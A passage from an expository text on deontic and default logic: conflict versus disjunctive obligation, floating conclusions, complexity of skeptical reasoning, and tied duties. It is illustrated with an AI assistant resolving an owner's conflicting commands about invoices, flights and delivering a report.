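○A means "A ought to be done". On the conflict account, ○A holds if at least one of the maximal consistent subsets, together with the facts, implies A. On the disjunctive account, ○A holds if every such subset, together with the facts, implies A.

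The case of the twins, each of whom you have promised a private dinner this evening, shows the difference. Both promises are binding, since neither outranks the other, and there are two maximal consistent subsets with one promise in each. On the conflict account, you ought to dine with the first twin and you ought to dine with the second. On the disjunctive account, neither of these holds, but you ought to dine with one or the other. (A further view, that equal duties cancel and leave none, is compatible with neither account.)

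The disjunctive ought has content here because it rules out a third possibility, staying at home. The invoice case has no third possibility. There the disjunctive account gives ○f and ○(p or ¬p), and the assistant cannot violate the second. A disjunctive ought guides action only if it is possible to violate both conflicting commands at once.

The idea behind the conflict account comes from Bas van Fraassen's *Values and the Heart's Command* (1973), which compares outcomes by the commands they satisfy. On his definition, A ought to be done if some outcome with A satisfies a set of commands that no outcome without A fully satisfies. If the assistant pays and files, it satisfies the payment and filing commands. If it doesn't pay, it can satisfy at most the budget and filing commands, so it ought to pay. By the same reasoning, it also ought not to pay, because filing without paying satisfies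 the budget and filing commands, and no outcome in which it pays satisfies both.

Step 2 compares commands two at a time, and a system that defines binding commands by pairwise defeat will report ties that the ranking could have settled. In Hansen's shopping example, any two of the three requests (cucumbers or spinach, no cucumbers, no spinach) are compatible, so none defeats another and all three are binding. The three pairs of requests are then the maximal consistent subsets. Under the conflict account, you are obliged to buy cucumbers, to buy spinach, and to buy neither. Under the disjunctive account, your only obligation is not to buy both. Brewka's procedure used the ranking to reach the obvious answer, spinach.

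### Combining obligations

A natural principle for obligations is that if you ought to do A and ought to do B, then you ought to do both. The disjunctive account satisfies this principle, because if every maximal consistent subset implies A and every one implies B, then every one implies both. The conflict account does not, because one subset may imply A and another B without any subset implying both. For example, on that account you ought to dine with each twin, but it isn't the case that you ought to dine with both.

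If the conflict account combined obligations whenever they were compatible, it would again imply an obligation to sell the office furniture. Let q stand for "sell the office furniture". From ○p we get ○(p or q), because p implies "p or q". We also have ○¬p. Since "p or q" and "¬p" are compatible, combining them gives ○((p or q) and ¬p), which implies ○q. The conflict account avoids this because it combines commands only within one subset, never conclusions drawn from different subsets, and neither subset in the invoice case implies q.

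Never combining obligations would lose too much. Horty's test case is Smith, who ought either to fight in the army or to perform alternative service, and who ought not to fight in the army. It seems to follow that he ought to perform alternative service. Neither premise implies this alone, so a logic that can't combine obligations can't derive it. Both of Horty's accounts can, because the two commands are compatible and so form the only maximal consistent subset, which implies alternative service.

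If a third command of equal rank requires Smith to fight in the army, there are two maximal consistent subsets. One contains the original pair of commands and implies alternative service. The other contains "army or service" and "army". On the conflict account, Smith still ought to perform alternative service, and he also ought to fight. On the disjunctive account, he ought to do one or the other, but is no longer obliged to perform alternative service. An assistant following the disjunctive account that had already begun arranging the service would lose its reason for doing so as soon as the new command arrived.

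### Does logic rule out real conflicts?

Some philosophers have argued that nobody can really have conflicting obligations. One version of the argument uses the combining principle and the principle that "ought" implies "can". Suppose that A and B each ought to be done, but doing both is impossible. The combining principle implies that "A and B" ought to be done. Since "ought" implies "can", "A and B" is then possible, which contradicts the supposition.

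On the conflict account, the argument fails at its first step. "Ought implies can" still holds for each obligation individually, because every maximal consistent subset is compatible with the facts. If the bank's payment system is down all day, no such subset contains the payment command, so the assistant has no obligation to pay. But the assistant may be unable to satisfy all its obligations together.

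On the disjunctive account, both principles hold and the supposition is false. In the twins case, your only obligation is to dine with one or the other, which you can do. More generally, you can fulfil all your disjunctive obligations at once by complying with any of the maximal consistent subsets.

Horty concludes that logic alone does not rule out real conflicts of obligation. The conflict account and the disjunctive account are both coherent, so choosing between them requires moral argument. The choice is easier when the obligations come from an owner's commands to an assistant, because she did give both instructions. The conflict account is a good record of what she asked for, but the disjunctive account is a better measure of whether the assistant has failed her, since no assistant could satisfy both demands.

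### The same choice in other logics

Input/output logic, which Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, writes a command as a pair (a, x), meaning "if a, then x is obligatory". Its constrained version, which Parent defines in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, handles conflicts. It considers every maximal subset of the commands whose output, given the facts, is consistent with a set of constraints, which in Parent's version are just the facts. The output of each subset is everything that follows when we treat its commands as plain implications. The full-meet output is the intersection of these outputs, and the full-join output is their union.

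For the invoice, the largest subsets are {command 1, command 3} and {command 2, command 3}, and their outputs are E₁ and E₂. Full meet therefore gives the same conclusions as skeptical consequence here, and full join the same as credulous consequence.

The agreement does not hold for Corporal O'Reilly's orders. With the ranking set aside, both of Reiter's extensions have the heat on, so turning on the heat is a skeptical consequence. Constrained output gives three subsets, because any two of the three orders are jointly consistent. One subset pairs the Colonel's order to open the window if the heat is on with the Major's order to keep it closed. Read as implications, these two orders imply that the heat is off. "Heat" is therefore not in every output, and the full-meet output includes only the weaker conclusion that the heat is on or the window is closed. Two skeptical systems can thus differ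 on whether to turn on the heating. The full-join output contains both "heat" and "no heat", while the union of Reiter's extensions contains "heat" but not "no heat".

Parent also connects the two outputs to another tradition, which derives obligations from a ranking of possible worlds by how good they are. He counts one world as at least as good as another if every obligation violated in the first is also violated in the second. The usual rule is that A ought to be done if it is done in all the best worlds. He proves that, once each obligation carries exceptions for the more specific obligations that override it, this rule matches full-meet output exactly. The proof assumes that the model contains a world for every consistent description.

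The best-worlds rule has trouble with conflicts that people assert outright. For both ○A and ○¬A to hold, A must be true in every best world and false in every best world. There can then be no best worlds, so every act is obligatory, as it was for a skeptical system without extensions. Parent's own rule requires only some world with A that is not worse than, or just as good as, any world without A. It allows ○A and ○¬A to hold together without making everything obligatory. Like the conflict account, it gives up the combining principle.

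In *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, Piazza and Sabatini (2025) choose the credulous side, arguing that a skeptical stance "would unduly inhibit normative inference by prematurely excluding viable obligations". In their logic, a statement is a credulous consequence if it belongs to at least one deontic extension (an extension made of obligations or of permissions). Every obligation also counts as a permission. In the invoice case, the logic therefore concludes that the owner requires payment, requires non-payment and permits each.

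In a logic that separates facts from obligations, the number of extensions can depend on the kind of condition a command has. The condition may be factual ("if the heat is on") or deontic ("if the heat ought to be on"), and an AI system's owners seldom say which they mean. If the Colonel's order has a factual condition, it is not triggered while the heat is still off, and there is one extension, with the heat on and the window closed. If its condition is deontic, the Captain's order is enough to trigger it, and there are two extensions.

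Piazza and Sabatini also use Witold Łukaszewicz's notion of extension, under which a rule can't apply if it would undermine an assumption that an earlier rule relied on. One of their examples has the form of these three commands: invite Ann unless you invite Ben, invite Ben unless you invite Carla, and invite Carla unless you invite Ann. Reiter's definition gives no extension. If you invite only Ann, you must also invite Ben because Carla isn't invited, but then the first command no longer supports inviting Ann. The other combinations fail in similar ways. Under Łukaszewicz's definition, once you invite Ann on the assumption that Ben isn't coming, you can't invite Ben. This gives three extensions with one guest each, so a skeptical system would conclude that it should invite one of the three. Under Reiter's definition, with no extensions, it would conclude that it should do everything.

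Adding commands never destroys a credulous consequence, because each old extension survives inside some new one. Adding a command can destroy a skeptical consequence, however. If the owner adds "do not file copies of invoices from abroad" and the invoice is from abroad, then filing drops out of the intersection of the extensions but stays in their union. Adding a conflicting command is therefore not enough to stop a credulous assistant. The owner must withdraw the old command or rank the new one above it.

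Their argument against skepticism is sound if the aim is to list the obligations that deserve consideration, for which the union of the extensions is the right list. But it doesn't support acting on the union, because their credulous agent accepts as many "individually consistent" obligations and permissions as possible, and these may still conflict with each other.

A credulous conclusion is also easier to justify in their system. Each line of a proof carries two sets of conditions. The first lists what must follow from the premises, and the second lists what must not. In their example, a man who prays ought to wear tefillin unless it is nighttime, so "it is nighttime" goes into the second set. One proof whose conditions are met is enough to establish a credulous conclusion, but a system has to account for every extension to establish a skeptical one.

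### What each answer costs to compute

Complexity theory makes this difference precise. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" answer when given the right guess. One example is deciding whether a set of statements can all be true together. A problem is in Σ₂ᵖ if a "yes" can be confirmed in the same way by a computer that can also consult a solver for NP problems, and in Π₂ᵖ if a "no" can be confirmed this way. Each higher subscript adds another layer of solver.

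To show that p is a credulous consequence, we guess which commands apply, check that they generate an extension, and check that p follows. That puts the problem in Σ₂ᵖ. To show that p is not a skeptical consequence, we guess an extension without p and check it in the same way, which puts skeptical reasoning in Π₂ᵖ. Rintanen establishes how far priorities change this:

| Problem | Partial ranking | Total ranking |
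|---|---|---|
| Skeptical, Baader–Hollunder or Brewka | Π₂ᵖ-complete | one level lower |
| Skeptical, lexicographic | in Π₃ᵖ, Δ₃ᵖ-hard | Δ₃ᵖ-complete |

A "hard" problem is at least as hard as anything in the class, and a "complete" problem is also in the class. The Π₂ᵖ entry is the same as for default logic without priorities. Δ₃ᵖ contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly with repeated calls to a solver for Σ₂ᵖ problems.

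The lexicographic method, under which O'Reilly should open the window, takes more computation because of how it handles a high-ranked command that only lower-ranked commands can trigger. Going down the ranking, it must check for each command whether any extension applies it along with all the commands already kept. The Baader–Hollunder and Brewka methods never look ahead like this. Under a total ranking, they always have exactly one command to apply next, so they run in polynomial time whenever the underlying logical tests do.

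Simple sets of commands can be much easier. Suppose that the facts settle every condition, that each command demands one thing or forbids one thing, and that the facts are a plain list with no rules among them. Rintanen gives a short procedure for testing whether a demand, say p, is a skeptical consequence:

1. If the facts include p, answer yes. If they include ¬p, answer no.
2. If no command demands p, answer no.
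3. If no command demands ¬p, answer yes.
4. If the command for p ranks above the command for ¬p, answer yes. Otherwise answer no.

For the invoice, the procedure returns yes for f at step 3 and no for both p and ¬p at step 4. Two "no" results at step 4 indicate a tie, which took only a few lookups to find.

Skeptical reasoning is no longer easy once the facts include rules about which things exclude each other. Suppose the commands are to attend various meetings, and the calendar shows which pairs of meetings overlap. Each command is still a single positive demand, and each calendar entry is a short statement such as "not both A and B". Rintanen proves that skeptical reasoning is co-NP-hard for theories of this general form, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P equals NP. Jonathan Stillman had shown that credulous reasoning stays tractable for the same kind of theory. A scheduling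 assistant may therefore find it easy to tell whether some way of complying includes a given meeting, but hard to tell whether every way does.

### Finding out that there is a second extension

To recognise a tie, a system that has found one extension must check whether there is another. It can use a subroutine from Rintanen's procedure for the lexicographic method. The subroutine determines whether some extension applies all the commands in a given set, a problem in Σ₂ᵖ. The system can run it on each command that its own extension leaves out.

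The system doesn't always need to search for other extensions. If all the commands are normal defaults, it can compute one extension E and quickly check whether E leaves any triggered commands undone. If it doesn't, E is the only extension.

To see why, suppose there is another extension, built one command at a time. Some command in its construction must add something outside E, since extensions of this kind never lie strictly inside one another. Everything accepted before the first such command belongs to E, so that command's condition also holds in E. E leaves the command undone, so the command is on the list.

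In the invoice case, E₁ leaves command 2 undone, and the subroutine then finds E₂. The list can also give false alarms. Suppose the owner tells the assistant to invite the consultant, to book the small room if the consultant is coming, and not to invite the consultant if the small room is booked. In the only extension, the assistant invites the consultant and books the small room. The third command is then triggered but left undone, so it is on the list. No other extension exists, because the assistant has no reason to book the small room until it has invited the consultant. The alarm may still be worth showing to the owner, who probably did not intend the commands to work this way.

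Commands that lost to a higher-ranked one will also appear on the list, so the system must check any further extension it finds against the ranking. Despite the worst-case results, a modest set of commands is manageable, since twenty commands have about a million subsets and a computer can check them all. With several hundred commands that is impossible, and the system depends on how well its solver handles the particular conflicts it meets.

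Choosing one extension takes the least computation, because software that completes the ranking arbitrarily never needs to look for a second one. Listing the commands it didn't carry out takes one more pass through the rules. A system that skips this pass saves very little computation and can't report to its owner that there was a choice to make.

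## Does a conclusion count if each extension reaches it differently?

In both extensions of the invoice case, the assistant files a copy because an invoice has arrived. A conclusion can also appear in every extension for a different reason in each. David Makinson and Karl Schlechta named these "floating conclusions" because they seem to float above the conflicting arguments for them. Logicians have disagreed since the late 1980s about whether a skeptical reasoner should accept them.

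The standard example, from Matthew Ginsberg, extends the Nixon case. Quakers are usually doves, who think military force is never appropriate. Republicans are usually hawks, who think any provocation justifies it. Nobody can be both, and both positions are politically extreme. Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican, so there are two extensions. He is politically extreme in both, in one because he is a dove and in the other because he is a hawk.

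To see why "skeptical" is ambiguous here, we need to track arguments as well as statements. An argument is a chain that starts from a fact and applies one rule after another.

| Argument | Dove extension | Hawk extension |
|---|---|---|
| Nixon was a Quaker | yes | yes |
| Nixon was a Republican | yes | yes |
| Quaker, so a dove, so extreme | yes | no |
| Republican, so a hawk, so extreme | no | yes |

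We can intersect the extensions' arguments first and then take the conclusions of those that remain. Only the arguments in the top two rows are in every extension, so we learn nothing beyond the facts. Or we can take the conclusions of each extension first and then intersect those, which adds that Nixon was extreme. In the simpler case about pacifism, the order makes no difference.

### The case for accepting them

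Ginsberg raised the example at a conference in 1987, after a talk on a theory that built one set of acceptable arguments and accepted whatever those arguments supported. Horty, who had worked on that theory with Richmond Thomason and David Touretzky, recounts why the example seemed fatal to it. The set can't contain both arguments for "extreme", since they conflict. Including only one would be arbitrary. If it contains neither, the theory can't conclude that Nixon was extreme, which Ginsberg thought was obvious.

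Stein (1989), in *Skeptical Inheritance*, called a system "ideally skeptical" if it draws exactly the inferences true in every credulous extension. She gave a fast algorithm that finds some of these inferences, and showed that finding all of them requires reasoning by cases. Her example, from Stein (1991), is a seedless grape vine, which may or may not count as a fruit plant. If it does, it is a plant, and if it doesn't, it is an arbor plant and therefore still a plant. No single chain of reasoning works in both cases, but it would be strange to doubt that a grape vine is a plant.

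Schlechta and Makinson (1992), in *On Principles and Problems of Defeasible Inheritance*, likewise concluded that a skeptic should keep the conclusions that all the extensions share, even if the extensions reach them by different arguments. They also reported a result of Schlechta's about schemes that avoid computing the extensions by giving each argument a status, such as valid, invalid, or invalid but still able to block others. Under a weak technical condition, no such scheme with a fixed, finite number of statuses always matches the intersection of the extensions. An argument's status can depend on how an earlier conflict was resolved, and the scheme has no way to keep track of that.

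These results show that certain methods miss floating conclusions. That is a flaw only if floating conclusions should be accepted, which Horty later questioned.

### Two siblings and a yacht

In his example, your parents have half a million dollars each. Both have a fatal disease and will certainly die within a month. You want to buy a yacht, but someone else will buy it by the end of the month unless you put down a large deposit now. The balance is due in six weeks, and you can pay it only if you inherit at least half a million dollars. Otherwise you lose the deposit.

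Your brother and sister have both talked to your parents about their wills, and as far as anyone knows, neither sibling has ever been wrong. Your brother writes that he will inherit your father's money and you will inherit your mother's. Your sister writes that she will inherit your mother's money and you will inherit your father's. Both add that you will be well off. You can't check, because your siblings are now out of reach and your parents are in a coma.

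Suppose your brother wrote that you will inherit your mother's money but not your father's, and your sister wrote that you will inherit your father's but not your mother's. If we treat each letter as a default, there are two extensions, one for each sibling, and in both you inherit from one parent. If you accept every conclusion the extensions share, you infer that you will inherit, so you should pay the deposit. If you accept only the arguments they share, you learn only what your siblings wrote, so you shouldn't pay it.

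Horty would keep the money, and so would most of the people he has informally asked. At least one of your siblings is wrong, so you can easily imagine that both are. Perhaps your father is leaving his money to your brother and your mother is leaving hers to your sister. Each letter would then be half right, and you would get nothing.

Horty argues that if only your brother had written, you could reasonably pay the deposit, since you rely on sources like him all the time, for example when a bank officer confirms that money is in your account. This is his answer to the objection that a letter is never good enough evidence for such a large purchase. If your sister's letter then makes you any less confident that you will inherit, a floating conclusion is less secure than one supported by a single unopposed argument. That difference is enough for Horty, because he claims only that a skeptic can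 coherently reject floating conclusions, not that every skeptic must.

His second example has the same structure. You command an army, and attacking the enemy's position would be suicide unless most of the enemy has left. One spy reports that the main force is retreating through the mountains, with a decoy along the river. The other reports that the main force is along the river and the decoy is in the mountains. Both say only a skeleton force remains. But both groups may be decoys, with the main force still waiting for you.

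### Must one extension be right?

Horty traces the appeal of floating conclusions to a valid form of argument. If B or C is true, and each implies A, then A is true. Suppose A belongs to both of two extensions, E₁ and E₂. To conclude that A is true, we also need the premise that E₁ or E₂ is correct, and Horty attacks this premise. Each extension is what some credulous reasoner would believe, and he sees no reason for a skeptic, who follows a different policy, to assume that one of those reasoners must be right.

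Sometimes the premise is reasonable and we just don't know which extension is correct. But the premise fails in the yacht and spy cases, and Horty thinks it fails in Ginsberg's example too. If you heard that a stranger was both a Quaker and a Republican, you might guess that the two influences moderated each other and left the stranger near the political centre.

He considers two objections to the yacht example. The first is that he has written the letters down badly. Your brother made two claims, ¬F and M, and your sister made two, F and ¬M. With a separate default for each claim, the conflicts over F and over M are independent, so there are four extensions:

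- F and M
- F and ¬M
- ¬F and M
- ¬F and ¬M

In the last extension you inherit nothing, so "F or M" no longer holds in all of them, and intersecting their conclusions does no harm. Horty calls this splitting "wishful formalization". He grants that it has some benefits, such as saving the sensible half of a statement whose other half is a contradiction. But a logic should work from premises close to what people actually said, and splitting requires the person writing them down to know the desired answer in advance.

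Splitting removed the doubtful conclusion about the inheritance, but it can also make a doubtful conclusion look well supported. In Prakken's *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, one witness says that the suspect stabbed the victim and another says that the suspect shot the victim. If we split each statement into "the suspect killed the victim" and a claim about the weapon, nobody disputes the first part. It then has unopposed support in every extension, even though two witnesses who disagree about the weapon are poor evidence that the suspect killed anyone.

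The second objection is that people hesitate to rely on the conclusion only because the deposit is large. Many would pay a one-dollar deposit on the strength of the two letters, so perhaps what follows from a set of defaults depends on how much is at stake. Horty finds this intriguing but points out that it would require a different kind of logic. A logic normally sorts statements into those that follow and those that don't, and this one would need further categories, with floating conclusions somewhere in the middle. Conceding the point does little harm to his position, since floating conclusions would still be weaker than the rest. But a list of skeptical consequences would then not be enough to act on, because it doesn't show which ones are floating. In default logic as Reiter defined it, extensions contain statements and not arguments, so software would have to record the arguments separately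 to tell the two kinds apart.

### Prakken's reply and what came of it

Prakken agrees with Horty about the spies but thinks the formal version leaves out an exception. We normally believe a witness, but not when another witness says something incompatible. If we write that exception down as a rule, the two spies undermine each other, as do the two witnesses to the killing. Neither report then supports a conclusion, so there is no floating conclusion to reject. He treats the yacht similarly. We presume that people are truthful about their intentions, but not once we learn that a parent has told different children different things. Some extensions then leave you with no inheritance.

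His general complaint is about arguing from examples. A single counterexample refutes a rule of deductive logic, but defaults are supposed to give way to further information. An apparent counterexample to a rule for defaults may therefore only be a case where the reader has assumed information that the example doesn't state.

Prakken wants to keep floating conclusions because some are plainly good. Brygt Rykkje was born in Holland, so he is presumably Dutch, but he has a Norwegian name, so he is presumably Norwegian. Dutch people and Norwegians both like ice skating. We can conclude that he likes ice skating without settling his nationality, because the conflict casts no doubt on the statistics behind either rule. Likewise, a judge need not choose between two readings of a legal norm if the defendant committed a tort under both.

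He also warns against rejecting floating conclusions by dropping an argument as soon as it meets an equally strong objection. Suppose Dixon lives in Chicago and is both a Quaker, which suggests he is a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests he is not. Suppose also that pacifists usually have no gun, that people in Chicago usually do, and that the rule about pacifists is stronger. A reasoner who drops both arguments about Dixon's pacifism has no objection left to the conclusion that he has a gun, even though he probably has none if he is a pacifist. Makinson and Schlechta called such dropped arguments zombies, because they are not accepted but should still be able to block others.

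The shortcut is just as risky with commands. Suppose the owner ranks "if you pay an invoice today, leave the remaining cash alone" above "move spare cash into savings every evening". An assistant that gives up on the payment question when it finds the tie will never apply the first command, so it will move the cash. An assistant that works out both extensions in full will see that in one of them the cash should stay put.

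In lecture slides, Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, accepts the ice-skating conclusion and leaves open how to distinguish the good cases from the bad. Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023), in *On Floating Conclusions*, took up that question. They collected ten examples and asked people, mostly academics, which conclusions they would accept. The answers, gathered informally, favoured four conclusions and went against six. These are some of them:

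| Conflicting claims | Shared conclusion | Accept? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary lives in Toronto (her spouse does); in Vancouver (she works there) | She lives in one of the two | yes | Nowhere in between is practical |
| Carol lives in College Park (her spouse does); in Alexandria (she works there) | She lives in one of the two | no | She may live in Washington, between them |
| Anna says a cup is red; Ben says it is yellow | Its colour has a longer wavelength than blue | yes | So would orange |
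| Anna says a cup is red; Ben says it is yellow | Its colour is a primary colour | no | It may be orange |
| One witness says Peter used a knife; another says a gun | Peter killed the victim | no | The clash discredits both witnesses |

Mary and Carol are a problem for Prakken's earlier reply. The same two rules apply to both women, so if he points to a hidden rule in Carol's case, he has to explain why Mary's doesn't have one. The 2023 proposal, which Prakken co-wrote, accepts a floating conclusion by default and gives two reasons to reject one, while allowing for others. The first is that the conclusion doesn't follow from some possibility between the conflicting claims. The second is that the conflict discredits the sources as a whole. In every example the conflicting claims can't both be true but can both be false, and each of the two reasons describes a way for both to be false.

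This explains the examples well because Schuster and colleagues chose the reasons to fit them. It also relies mostly on judgement. The rules don't include the fact that College Park is a short drive from Washington, so a system that had only the rules could not distinguish Carol's case from Mary's.

### From reports to commands

Almost all of these examples are about what to believe. An owner's commands may have the same form but call for a different answer, as another example from Horty's slides shows. A weak source favours P, a stronger one favours not-P, and the strongest tells you to disregard the second. If the sources are mathematicians ranked by reliability, and the third says the second is too unreliable to trust on a proof, you shouldn't trust the first either, since the first is even less reliable. If they are a captain, a major and a colonel, and the colonel tells you to ignore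 the major's order, you should obey the captain.

Floating conclusions might therefore always be safe when they come from commands. Jan Broersen suggested something similar about desires. In his account, conflicting beliefs cancel out because beliefs are meant to fit the world, but conflicting desires both remain in force because they concern how the world should be. Whichever desire wins, their shared consequence follows. His example is Susan, who wants to study in Amsterdam, where her boyfriend is, and in Utrecht, where her best friend is. Housing will be hard to find in either city, so she should expect trouble finding a room.

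Schuster and colleagues reject this explanation. The ice-skating case involves only beliefs, yet its conclusion is good. And if Carol *wanted* to live in each of her two cities, we still couldn't conclude that she would live in one of them, because she might settle for Washington.

The worry about discredited sources does mostly disappear with commands. If two witnesses contradict each other, at least one is wrong about what happened, but an owner whose commands conflict may have meant both and just not foreseen the case. There are exceptions. If one command sends parcels to her flat and another to her office, the conflict may be a sign that she has moved and that neither address is current. The worry about a third possibility remains, because an owner who learns that her commands conflict may want something that neither mentions.

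### Telling the accountant, insuring the trip

Suppose the owner of the small firm adds two commands: "if you pay, tell the accountant" and "if you hold payment, tell the accountant". Writing t for "tell the accountant", these are p : t / t and ¬p : t / t, and the two extensions become

E₁ = Th({i, b, p, f, t}) and E₂ = Th({i, b, ¬p, f, t}).

Filing the copy, f, has one argument behind it in both extensions. Telling the accountant is a floating conclusion, since in E₁ it depends on paying and in E₂ on not paying. A system that intersects arguments would leave the accountant uninformed. That would be a mistake, because the invoice will either be paid or not, and the owner has said what to do in each case. She can't turn out to want some third thing. (If one command asks for the message "paid" and the other for "on hold", the extensions share only the requirement to send some message.)

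Now suppose she has to visit a client in another city. One command is to book airline A for visits to this client, and another is to book airline B for winter trips. It is winter, she will make the trip only once, and every flight booking requires insurance. The two extensions are "A and insurance" and "B and insurance", so insurance is a floating conclusion here too, and the disjunctive account of obligation would also make it a duty. But when the owner hears about the conflict, she may decide to take the train, and the insurance would be wasted. An assistant that strictly followed the skeptical rule would even buy insurance without booking a flight, because neither booking is in both extensions.

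People usually give commands like these to say which airline to use when they fly, so the owner probably hasn't ruled out the train, even though both commands are to book a flight. If she also wants to fly on every visit to this client, that is a further command. "Fly to this client" would then be in both extensions, and insurance would follow from it by the same argument in each, so insurance would no longer be a floating conclusion.

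Horty's method of taking one letter away gives the same results. If the assistant had only the command about airline A, it would book A and insure the trip. Learning of the second command should make it less sure that the owner will fly at all. But in the invoice case, the command to pay is reason enough to tell the accountant, and learning that the budget has run out doesn't weaken that reason.

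The test is whether one of the extensions is bound to match what the owner wants. The system can do part of this mechanically, by listing the competing demands and checking whether the facts alone guarantee that at least one of them will hold. "Pay or don't pay" is true whatever the facts are, but nothing guarantees "book A or book B". Without that guarantee, the system has to consider what else the owner might want and check whether the conclusion would still follow. Suppose each flight command also led to a command to keep the day free in her calendar. If she wanted to take a train instead, the journey would take up the day too, so blocking it out is safe. Similarly, a cup that is red, yellow or orange has a colour with a longer wavelength than blue, whichever of the three it is.

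The mechanical part depends on how accurately someone has written the commands down. If a programmer assumes there are only two airlines and writes "book B" as "don't book A", the check will pass, and the insurance rule will become "if you don't book A, buy insurance", which is wrong if you take a train. The opposite error, giving "hold payment" its own symbol unconnected to "don't pay", is less harmful, because the check will fail and the system will be needlessly cautious about telling the accountant.

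Default logic also has a gap that works against the owner here. Suppose she withdraws both payment commands but keeps the two about the accountant. The assistant now knows neither p nor ¬p, so neither remaining command is triggered, and t is in no extension. Before, the tied payment commands put p in one extension and ¬p in the other, and t followed in both. The invoice will still be either paid or unpaid by the end of the day, so the assistant should apply the commands again then, when either p or ¬p is a fact.

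Passing the test doesn't oblige anyone to accept floating conclusions. Schuster and colleagues describe a man whom the police stop with stolen jewellery in his car. He either stole it or bought it from the thief, and both are crimes. A German court can convict him of the crime with the lesser penalty, while a Dutch court can't convict him without evidence of which one he committed. An owner can make a similar choice command by command. If she must give her auditor a definite reason for every expense, she may want the assistant to spend money only when it can name the instruction that calls for it, but let it send messages on weaker grounds.

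## What can a system do if it acts only on what all extensions share?

A skeptical assistant does only what every extension requires, so it files the copy of the invoice and leaves the payment question open. This is more useful than stopping work whenever two commands conflict. If two of the owner's twenty commands conflict and the rest don't depend on them, the assistant can still carry out the other eighteen.

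Parent discusses a similar example from Horty about table manners. You ought not to eat with your fingers, you ought to put your napkin on your lap, and if someone serves you asparagus, you ought to eat it with your fingers. The asparagus rule overrides the first rule but gives you no reason to ignore the second, so you should still put your napkin on your lap. Likewise, an assistant that handles a conflict well sets aside only the commands that the conflict affects.

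The skeptical policy also keeps the assistant's own preferences out of the decision, because the commands and the facts alone determine what the extensions share. It makes no difference whether a designer built the assistant to favour prompt payment or thrift.

Even a task that all extensions share can force the assistant to choose between them. If the filing software has only two folders, "paid" and "on hold", the assistant can't file the copy without indicating something about payment, so it needs a third folder.

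### Ann and Bo

Suppose the owner's firm has just finished a report, and the only copy is a signed paper original. One standing command is to send finished reports to Ann by five o'clock. Another is to send them to Bo by five, and neither outranks the other. The assistant books the couriers.

Let a stand for "send the report to Ann" and b for "send it to Bo". Because there is only one copy, the facts include ¬(a and b). One extension contains a and the other contains b, so an assistant that performs only the acts in both sends the report to no one. By five o'clock it has broken both commands, although it could have obeyed one of them. In Goble's *Prima Facie Norms, Normative Conflicts, and Dilemmas*, Ada has promised to take her son to the circus on Friday afternoon, but she ought to be at a committee meeting at the same time. If she stays at home, she too fails to meet either obligation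 when she could have met one.

The extensions do share one statement about the delivery, "a or b". It is a floating conclusion, since one extension contains it because of Ann and the other because of Bo. A skeptical assistant that looks only for shared acts finds nothing to do about the report, while one that looks for shared requirements finds that it must send the report to Ann or Bo and that doing nothing violates this requirement.

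### Do tied duties cancel?

Philosophers disagree about what a person must do in such a tie. In *When Can One Requirement Override Another?*, Rajczi (2002) describes the usual view before attacking it: no particular action is required, and "At most, we have a requirement to do one thing or the other." The words "at most" leave open whether we have even that requirement.

Earl Conee and Philippa Foot hold that you need not do either act. Foot accepts that, in one sense of "obligation", two irreconcilable obligations can exist, much as two social engagements can clash. But obligations in that sense are claims on you that don't yet settle what you must do. Alan Donagan and David Brink hold that you must do one of the two. Brink holds in *Moral conflict and its structure* (1994) that the only obligation left in an insoluble conflict is the disjunctive one.

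Ordinary cases support Donagan and Brink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes someone who can save either of two drowning people but not both. Few would say that she does wrong whichever she saves, but it would be strange to conclude that she may save neither. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) makes a similar point about equally needy people. Failing to help a particular one need not be wrong, though deciding to help none might be. German criminal law also lets a person with two equal duties to rescue choose which to fulfil, and according to the teaching text *Der rechtfertigende Notstand und verwandte Fälle*, the choice doesn't require a good motive.

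The idea that equal duties cancel probably comes from picturing a pair of scales. The picture fits the invoice, because a reason to pay is a reason against not paying, and equal weights leave the scales level. It doesn't fit Ann and Bo, because the two commands balance each other but both count against a third option, sending the report to nobody.

Conee's later work seems to point the same way. Vallentyne's *Moral Dilemmas and Comparative Conceptions of Morality* (1992) reports that Conee came to define an absolute obligation as something you do in all the morally best lives open to you. If we replace "morally best" with "best by the owner's commands", the best courses of action are sending the report to Ann and sending it to Bo. Neither act is part of both courses, but sending it to Ann or Bo is. Conee could reply that obligations apply to acts, and that sending the report to Ann or Bo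 is not a third act. But then his theory would give no grounds for criticizing the idle assistant, which is a strange result for a theory that compares lives.

Vallentyne's objection to Conee suggests a third reading. Under some standards, even the best available option may not be good enough. If a club absolutely prohibits breaking promises, a member who has made two conflicting promises will break the rules whatever she does. If the owner's commands work like the club's rules, every option is forbidden.

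| Reading | May the assistant send the report to nobody? | May it let the invoice go unpaid today? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither act is required (Conee, Foot) | yes | yes |
| One of the two is required (Donagan, Brink) | no | yes |
| Every option is forbidden (the club's rules) | no, but it may not send it to Ann or Bo either | no, but it may not pay either |

The third reading accurately records which commands were broken but gives no guidance, because it condemns every option equally. Few owners would judge an assistant that way if it had done the best it could. The first two readings differ over the report but not over the invoice, where the assistant can't break both commands. *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* gives a much graver case of this form, in which the only way to stop a bomb from destroying a city is to torture a terrorist. If the reasons on each side are equally strong,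 the disjunctive requirement is to torture him or not to torture him, which nobody can violate.

For Ann and Bo, then, the disjunctive reading is the better default, but it can be wrong. If they represent opposite sides in a lawsuit, sending the report to the wrong one could do far more harm than missing a deadline, and the owner would want the assistant to keep it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers likewise find the disjunctive answer less plausible when each option is something one must not do than when each is something one must do. The same tie can be described as "break at least one command" or "obey at least one command", and the two descriptions suggest different attitudes to doing nothing.

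### Why Brink's procedure doesn't give the disjunctive duty

Brink wants the assistant to send the report to Ann or Bo, but his own procedure for working out obligations doesn't produce that result. The procedure starts from prima facie obligations, which are duties that hold unless something outweighs them. One of these becomes an actual obligation only if it outranks every rival. Applied to the owner's commands, it works like this:

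1. List the triggered commands. They are "send the report to Ann", "send it to Bo" and, if an invoice has also come in, "file a copy of the invoice".
2. Keep a command only if it outranks every triggered command that conflicts with it.
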